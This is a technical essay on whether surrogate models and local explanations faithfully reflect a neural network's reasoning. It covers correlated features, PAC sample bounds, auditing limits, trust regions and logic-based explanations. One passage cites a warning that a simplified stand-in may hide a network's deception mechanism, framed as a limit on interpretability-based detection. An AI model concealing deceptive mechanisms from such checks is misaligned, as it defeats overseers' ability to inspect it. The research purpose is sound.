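The network is the case c = 1. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) states the rule that more observations of the same kind can't distinguish between explanations that imply the same observations. It adds that a penalty on complexity may select one of them without showing that it is true. Ridge regression does this here. If all the recorded readings are positive, the network's output is a, and the coefficients of a and b must add up to about 1. The sum of their squares is smallest when each is one half, so ridge regression weights the two thermometers equally, although B has no effect on the network.

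A surrogate that uses the wrong feature can score well even if that feature doesn't exactly match the one the network uses. Suppose the network outputs thermometer A's reading, a, and that a and thermometer B's reading, b, have mean zero, equal variance and correlation ρ. The best linear surrogate that uses only b is ρ·b, and its R² is ρ², which is 0.98 when ρ is 0.99 and 0.90 when ρ is 0.95. Interpolating between independently drawn inputs in fixed proportions doesn't lower these scores, because it shrinks the variances and the covariance by the same factor and so leaves the correlation unchanged.

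Changing the readings independently exposes the error. If they vary by the same amount but are uncorrelated, the surrogate g = b has an R² of −1. Such inputs never occurred in the records, but finding out which thermometer the network uses requires knowing what would happen if the readings differed.

Rudin describes a dispute over Compas, the proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the model depended on race as well as age and criminal history, and accused Compas of depending on race too. Rudin replies that Compas appears to be nonlinear and may not use race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so it could presumably stand in for effects that a linear model captures badly. ProPublica's model therefore can't settle whether Compas uses race.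 *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that explanations often depend on different variables from the black box, because variables are so often correlated. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. A summary can still matter, since a difference in scores between racial groups affects defendants whichever features produce it.

### How often different reasons give the same outputs

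The thermometers show that matching outputs can have different reasons behind them, but not how often this happens. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among networks that differ only by chance. They trained networks in groups of 100 on three tabular datasets and two image datasets. Within a group, they varied the initial weights, the order of the training data, or which units were randomly switched off during training. They then used four methods to compare the attributions of networks that were about equally accurate and gave the same class to the same input.

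Networks that predicted the same class sometimes appeared to rely on different features. On the tabular data, changing the initial weights generally produced the least overlap in the most important features. Apicella and colleagues acknowledge that attributions don't establish what happens inside a network, and some of the disagreement may come from errors in the attribution methods. The networks also weren't trained on one another's outputs, whereas a surrogate is trained on the outputs of the network it imitates. But if two features match in the data, those outputs don't help identify which one the network uses.

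*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises the same problem for language models, noting that two equally accurate models can give contradictory attributions for the same input. Its solution is to build models that all calculate attributions from the same fixed set of concepts. Different training runs still produce different weights, but the explanations use the same terms.

*Surrogate Fidelity* compares the predictions and attributions of eleven existing language models. The main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage. For predictions, it compared how strongly two models favoured "yes" over "no". For attributions, it deleted one sentence at a time and compared how much each deletion changed that preference. The scores are squared correlations, which, unlike R², ignore differences in scale. The table gives the median over pairs of models.

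| Questions compared | Agreement in predictions | Agreement in attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is true | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is false | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is true and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer is false and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The first row suggests that agreement between models is higher for answers than for reasons. The gap was wider when single words were deleted instead of sentences, with agreement of 0.719 for predictions and 0.168 for attributions. Across all seven settings, predictions agreed more than attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons. Measurement noise doesn't explain the gap, because repeated measurements of the attributions agreed at 0.913 or higher.

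The other rows show that much of the agreement in predictions disappears among questions with the same correct answer, so the predictions agreed largely because both models answered correctly. Among questions that both models got right, the effects of deleting sentences matched more closely than how strongly each model favoured the answer. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that these models generally share answers but not reasons.

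The result still weakens the argument that a surrogate is faithful because it predicts the network's outputs. Two models that are both usually right will agree most of the time, whatever their reasons, so a surrogate of an accurate network can match many of the network's outputs by being accurate itself. A tester can guard against this by scoring the surrogate separately on inputs that the network gets wrong, where shared accuracy can't explain the agreement.

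*Surrogate Fidelity* also tested when one model's reasons carry over to another, using Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, as a stand-in for GPT-4o. In the third of cases where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, that sentence was also the most influential one for GPT-4o 82 percent of the time. Chance would give 29 percent, and a simple method based on word overlap gave 63 percent. In the remaining cases, Qwen's top sentence matched GPT-4o's only 47 percent of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help predict when its reasons would carry over.

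These attributions also come from comparing outputs, but on inputs with a sentence removed. Two models can give the same outputs on the original passages and different outputs after a deletion, just as the network and the surrogate give different outputs once a thermometer breaks. A prediction test that includes such changes therefore gives better evidence about reasons than one that uses only complete passages.

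### Changing the inside of the network

Two models can compute their outputs differently and still give the same output on every input. The two ways of computing |x| with ReLU units are a simple example. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves a similar result for models with several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that selects one of them for each input.

Two models can select the same experts and produce the same outputs on every input for different reasons. In the first model, a shared component produces the entire output and the experts contribute nothing, while in the second, the selected expert produces the entire output. A tester can tell them apart only by overriding the router. If the tester forces each model to use a random expert, the second model's output changes to that expert's answer, while the first model's output stays the same. With four experts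 that always give different answers, the first model matches the forced expert's answer only 25 percent of the time.

Whether the reasons match matters when researchers look for dangerous mechanisms in a simplified stand-in for a network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that failing to find a mechanism for deception in the stand-in doesn't show that the network has none, because the two may compute the same output differently. They suggest interchange interventions, in which a researcher copies internal values from one input's calculation into another's. If the stand-in is faithful, the same swap should change its output in the same way as it changes the network's.

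Studying a network's internal calculations doesn't guarantee a final explanation of how it works. Barez and colleagues describe three groups that each studied in detail the internal calculations of small networks that had learned a type of algebra. The second group argued that the first group's analysis was incomplete and proposed an alternative, and the third group then found both analyses incomplete.

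*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit equally well. Sometimes there is too little evidence to tell them apart, as with the thermometer records, and the paper recommends limiting which explanations are allowed. In other cases the network has several mechanisms, each sufficient for the same output, and researchers need more targeted interventions. For example, a network that outputs the larger of |a| and |b| responds to either thermometer when the other is stuck at zero. A tester who disabled only one thermometer would conclude that the network relies on the other, which is only part of the explanation.

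A defender of prediction tests could answer that some of these disagreements are harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) discusses evidence that structurally different parts of a network can carry out the same computation. If so, two explanations that name different parts may describe that computation equally well. This reply is reasonable for the two ways of computing |x|, at least for users who care only about which output each input produces. It fails for the thermometer surrogate, which gives the wrong output when the readings differ.

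### When prediction is enough

Someone who only wants to predict a network's outputs may not care about its reasons. An explanation then only needs to match the network on the inputs that matter to them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a version of this view, treating an explanation as a surrogate used to answer a chosen set of questions and judging it by how well it answers them. Oh and Jin argue that reliable predictions don't reveal how a phenomenon works, but they accept that a reliable model can justify believing its predictions without any account of why they are right.

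In the thermometer example, an energy company that wants to forecast the room's electricity use can rely on the surrogate as long as both thermometers work. It would gain nothing from learning that the network reads A instead of B. Barez and colleagues also see value in explanations based only on behaviour if they let people predict a model's behaviour in held-out cases. They cite a finding that current tools for examining a model's internals don't clearly help automated agents that investigate models.

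A user who needs only predictions can often query the network itself. A surrogate is useful when the network is slow, expensive or unavailable, or when a person wants to anticipate its decisions without a computer. The user must then know in advance which inputs will matter. Testing Friedman and colleagues' simplified networks on familiar bracket patterns would have been enough for a user who expected only those patterns, but would have misled anyone who later met new ones.

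Predicting which inputs will matter is harder when people act on the explanation. If the building's staff believe that the network uses thermometer B, they may maintain B carefully and neglect A. A is then more likely to fail while B keeps working, which is the case that the surrogate gets wrong. A rejected loan applicant who is told that income was decisive may take a second job. This raises their income but not their savings or years of employment, though all three may usually rise together in the lender's records. If the network relies on savings, it will reject the applicant again.

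## What a finite number of tests can establish

A tester who knows which inputs will matter can calculate how many of them to test. Suppose that the network f and the surrogate g both return a decision, such as "approve" or "deny", and that the tester finished g before drawing any test inputs. The tester draws n inputs independently from some distribution, and f and g agree on all of them. If they really disagreed on a share ε of that distribution, the probability of n agreements in a row would be

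(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn)

The right-hand side equals δ when ε = ln(1/δ)/n. The tester can therefore say, with confidence 1 − δ, that the true disagreement rate is below ln(1/δ)/n. For 300 agreements and δ = 0.05, this bound is 3.0/300, or about 1 percent.

This formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of features. The result is still useful after a few disagreements. With 3 disagreements in 300 tests, the 95 percent limit rises to about 2.6 percent. Ruling out rare errors takes many tests, since a limit of 0.01 percent requires 30,000 agreements. For numerical outputs, the tester must first define agreement, for example as a difference of at most 0.05.

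The inputs have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong when testing on weighted averages. Pairing 25 real inputs in every possible way gives 300 midpoints, but each input contributes to 24 of them, so they are not independent. If the tester uses each input only once, there are 12 independent midpoints, and the limit is 25 percent.

The guarantee also covers only the distribution the tester sampled. The surrogate that read the wrong thermometer would agree with the network on all 300 records. The 1 percent limit would be correct for records in which the two thermometers match, but it would not apply to records taken after one of them breaks.

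### Choosing the surrogate from many

If a tester tries 20 surrogates on the same 300 inputs and keeps one with a perfect score, a bad surrogate has up to 20 chances to pass by luck. The limit then becomes ln(20/δ)/n, or about 2 percent. The same reasoning applies to the sample used for fitting, except that the candidates are now all the surrogates that the method could have produced. With |H| candidates, a surrogate that makes no errors on its own fitting sample has a disagreement rate of at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, if the sample size m satisfies

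m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* extends this to trees that make up to k errors on the fitting sample:

m ≥ (1/ε) · [ln(|H| (k + 1) ε^(1−k) / δ) + k] + k

"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", where δ corresponds to "probably" and ε to "approximately". In the experiments, four BERT-type language models filled in "she" or "he" in sentences about a person's birth period, birthplace and occupation. The sentences have 22 yes-or-no features, and the paper estimates the number of trees with n questions as n²², which is about 31 billion for three questions. For a disagreement rate of at most 20 percent with 90 percent confidence, the formula requires 124 sentences for a three-question tree with no errors, and 546 for an 18-question tree with up to 15 errors. The trees mostly split on occupation, and their most common rule linked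 "nurse" to "she".

The proof wrongly treats ε⁰, which is 1, as no larger than ε when k = 0. The simpler formula gives 133 sentences instead of 124. But that formula replaces (1 − ε)^m with the larger e^(−εm). Without this approximation, 119 sentences are enough, so the published figure of 124 is still sufficient.

The guarantee wasn't really needed here, because the template allows only 360 different sentences. That is fewer than some of the sample sizes the guarantee requires, so the researchers could have queried every sentence and measured the disagreement exactly. Even with a larger template, a held-out test would need fewer sentences. Once the tree is fixed, 12 fresh sentences without a disagreement give the same 20 percent limit with the same confidence.

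### Few real inputs fall in a small region

Any input can help test a surrogate for the whole network, but a local explanation covers only one region, so only inputs in that region can test it. There may be hardly any. Suppose the data have 20 independent features, each spread evenly over its range, and an explanation covers a box spanning half of each range. The box holds 0.5²⁰ of the data, or about one input in a million, so collecting 300 real inputs from it would take about 300 million records. Correlated features make this less extreme. If all 20 features were copies of a single number, the box would hold half of the data.

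A tester who can query the network can generate 300 inputs inside the box. The guarantee then applies to the artificial distribution, as with neighbourhood fidelity. People who receive explanations usually can't query the network, so they have only the cases they know about.

### Auditing explanations without queries

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider a company that screens job applicants with a machine-learning model and gives each one a decision and an explanation. The company wants to look fair, and it controls both the model and the explainer. The applicants don't trust the company, so they pool their data, decisions and explanations, and an auditor checks the pool for contradictions.

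In their framework, the explanation for applicant x is a region R_x together with a simple classifier g_x that should match the model f within it. Three quantities matter:

- The local loss at x is the probability that g_x and f disagree on a random real input from R_x.
- The explainability loss is the share of applicants whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ, a threshold that the auditor chooses. This is what the auditor wants to estimate.
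- The locality λ is the share of real inputs that fall in the smallest region.

The auditor can test one applicant's explanation only on other applicants in the same region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's own auditing algorithm splits the pool in two and uses one part to test the explanations given to the other. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it needs

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

applicants, where ε₁ is the permitted relative error in the threshold and ε₂ the permitted error in the estimated share. With γ, ε₁ and ε₂ all at 0.1, this is about 100,000 applicants if every region holds a tenth of the data. If the smallest holds a millionth, it is about 10 billion.

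Combining a little evidence from each of many regions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that every explanation from company A is wrong for 10 percent of the people in its region. At company B, 90 percent of explanations are right for everyone in their region, and the other 10 percent are wrong for everyone except the applicant who received them. With γ = 0.5, the explainability loss is zero for A and 10 percent for B. But if each region contains only one other applicant, the auditor sees 10 percent disagreement at both companies. To tell them apart, the auditor needs at least two other applicants in the same region.

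A more elaborate version of this idea gives the lower bound. For any auditing method, there is a classifier and an explainer for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time, unless the number of applicants exceeds roughly

1 / (ε · λ^(1−cε))

where ε is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂, and c is a constant. For small ε, this grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, as the algorithm's requirement does. The explanations in the hard case are very simple, since each one claims a single decision throughout a box.

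The size of λ in practice is less certain. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a dataset of three concentric spheres in d dimensions, where points on the middle sphere receive one decision and points on the inner and outer spheres receive the other. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation that applies within a ball either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 20 features, that is less than one input in a billion. They argue that explanations of images are similarly narrow, since a map of the important pixels in one photograph would hardly apply to another, but they didn't measure the regions of any real explainer. They consider Anchors auditable on tabular data with few features. Their framework excludes SHAP because it specifies neither a region nor a local classifier.

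They conclude that only an auditor with more access to the model can check such explanations. That access solves only part of the problem. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) study how many labelled inputs are needed to estimate the average decision in each input's neighbourhood. An auditor needs this average to check a rule under which every input in a region gets the same decision. They prove that the required number grows almost in proportion to the size of the largest set of inputs that lie outside one another's neighbourhoods and each have a neighbour with the opposite decision. This remains true when the auditor knows the classifier completely, because the average also depends on which real inputs occur in each region.

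### What a correct explanation reveals

A correct explanation can still be useless. "The network denied this loan because its output was 'deny'" is true of every denial. Günther and colleagues make this precise by starting with F, the set of functions that the network might be, given what the recipient already knows. They then define two smaller sets:

- F_predict contains the functions in F with the same output as the network at x0.
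- F_explain contains the functions in F_predict for which the same explanation would also be correct.

The explanation is informative if F_explain has a lower Rademacher complexity than F_predict, meaning that its functions are worse at fitting random labels. Ruling out a few functions isn't enough. For example, the gradient of a decision tree is zero at almost every input, so learning that it is zero at x0 rules out only the trees that split exactly there, and the remaining trees can fit random labels just as well. But if the recipient knows that the function is linear, the prediction and gradient at x0 leave only one candidate.

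The table gives some of their results:

| Explanation | Not informative if the function could be | Informative if the function is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | One with limited slopes and curvature |
| SHAP | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| A rule that holds for less than 100% of its region | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
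| A rule that holds for its whole region | – | A tree of any depth |
| Some input with a different decision | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| The nearest input with a different decision | – | A tree of any depth |

SHAP's failure is the least obvious, because SHAP averages the function over much of the input space. But the SHAP values at x0 depend only on the function's overall average and on inputs that share at least one feature value with x0. A deep enough tree can fit any labels on a finite sample using leaves too small to contain any inputs that share a feature value with x0, while the rest of the tree keeps the SHAP values unchanged.

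The two explanations that remain informative for trees of any depth both describe a whole region without exceptions. The nearest input with a different decision does this indirectly, since every closer input must get the same decision as x0. Practical software usually finds only some nearby input with a different decision, which doesn't rule out closer ones.

This definition seems too strict for some purposes. Suppose a lender approves 99 percent of applicants with an income of at least 65,000. Someone who knows this can predict approval for a random applicant in that group and be right 99 percent of the time. Yet for any finite list of such applicants, a deep enough tree could deny all of them and still approve 99 percent of the group, so the rule isn't informative in Günther and colleagues' sense. The limit from 300 agreements similarly helps to predict a random case but guarantees nothing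 about a particular one.

The result also depends on how much the recipient knows. A trained network isn't an arbitrary differentiable function, and Günther and colleagues note that accurate image classifiers can have low curvature. Their definition is binary, so it can't show how much curvature would make a gradient useless in practice.

An explanation can make up for missing knowledge by being locally stable, meaning it comes with a radius around x0 and a limit on how fast it changes within that radius. Günther and colleagues proved that locally stable gradients are informative for differentiable functions with limited slopes, even if the curvature has no limit. In the |x| example, a slope of 1 throughout the interval from 0 to 2 determines every output in it, while a slope of 1 at x0 = 1 alone doesn't determine the output anywhere else. Someone must still establish that the claim holds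 for the whole region.

### Trust regions found by querying

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, use only queries to search for such a region, which they define as the largest box centred on x0 in which the explanation's fidelity, 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|, is at least θ at every point. Their algorithm, Ecertify, tests a box by querying points in it. If it finds no violation, it tries a box up to twice as wide. Otherwise, it tries one whose width is halfway between that of the failed box and that of the last box that passed.

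For |x| with g(x) = x, x0 = 1 and θ = 0.75, the explanation may be off by at most 0.25. It reaches this error at x = −0.125, so the correct half-width is 1.125. Starting from 1, the search would try 2, 1.5 and 1.25, find a violation each time, and then accept 1.125.

A box passes if the algorithm finds no violation, so the guarantee is probabilistic. With Q uniformly random queries in a region, the probability that the lowest fidelity found is within ε of the true minimum is at least

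1 − e^(−Q·s)

where s is the share of the region in which fidelity is that close to the minimum. If s is 0.001, then 10,000 queries will almost certainly find the problem. If s is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 1 percent chance. The tester doesn't know s and has to estimate it from the same queries, which are unlikely to reveal a very small pocket of errors. Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore also offer an adaptive strategy that concentrates its queries near the worst points found so far.

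They tested the algorithm on artificial functions with up to 10,000 features and known correct half-widths. With 10,000 features and 100 queries per region, the adaptive strategy found an average half-width of 0.000078, which is safely below the correct value of 0.0001. With ten features and 10,000 queries per region, however, another of their strategies averaged 0.117 instead of 0.1, so at least some of the boxes it certified contained violations.

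They also ran the search on photographs from ImageNet. The different strategies mostly found similar widths, but nobody knows the correct ones. On a credit dataset with 23 features, explanations for other applicants inside a trust region shared 85 percent of their top five features with the certified explanation, compared with 77 percent for applicants outside. So the regions seem informative, although the difference is modest.

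Knowing more about the network can replace queries altogether. If its output never changes faster than l per unit of distance and a linear explanation with coefficients α is exact at x0, then the error stays within a limit t up to a distance of

t / (‖α‖ + l)

For |x|, this is 0.25 / (1 + 1) = 0.125. The result is certain, but the half-width is only a ninth of the correct one.

### Space explanations proved by logic

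Someone who has the network's weights can prove a claim about a region instead of sampling it. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, define a space explanation as a logical formula about the features such that every input satisfying it gets the same class. They find these formulas by Craig interpolation, which has nothing to do with averaging inputs. It starts with two statements that can't both be true:

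- A: the input is x0.
- B: the input lies within the allowed ranges, and the network, with its actual weights, gives it a different class from x0.

A program called a solver proves the contradiction. Craig interpolation then extracts from the proof a third statement, I, that follows from A, contradicts B, and mentions only the variables that A and B share, which are the input features. Since I contradicts B, no allowed input that satisfies I can get a different class.

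Suppose a classifier outputs "high" if |x| is above 0.5, and the input x0 is 1. The formulas "x = 1", "x ≥ 0.75" and "x > 0.5" all include x0 and guarantee the output "high", but they cover very different ranges of inputs. Labbaf and colleagues compared five interpolation algorithms, and the most cautious one always returned only x0 itself. The others usually let every feature vary somewhat. Formulas can also combine features. For a network that predicts heart attacks, some formulas relate a patient's age to cholesterol or blood pressure.

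The table shows average results for one of the less cautious algorithms. The last column gives the number of inequalities left after removing every unnecessary one.

| Network | Features | Hidden units | Seconds per explanation | Inequalities | After full simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack risk | 13 | 50 | 0.04 | 51 | 6.4 |
| Obesity level | 15 | 40 in three layers | 0.30 | 46 | Timed out |
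| Handwritten digits | 784 | 200 | 10.4 | 209 | Timed out |

The proof rules out a missed violation, but these networks are tiny by current standards. The running time stayed fairly stable as Labbaf and colleagues enlarged the images but rose considerably when they added layers. Their tool doesn't yet handle convolutional networks, a standard design for images. A formula with 209 inequalities is also hard to call an explanation, even if it is correct.

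A proof can reject some explanations that pass every test on recorded data. Suppose the heating network's class is "high power" when thermometer A reads more than one degree from the target. The formula "B reads below −1" fits all the records, but the solver would reject it because A could read zero at the same time. The solver would accept "A and B both read below −1", which is true even though B has no effect. Full simplification would remove the condition on B, but that step timed out on the two larger networks.
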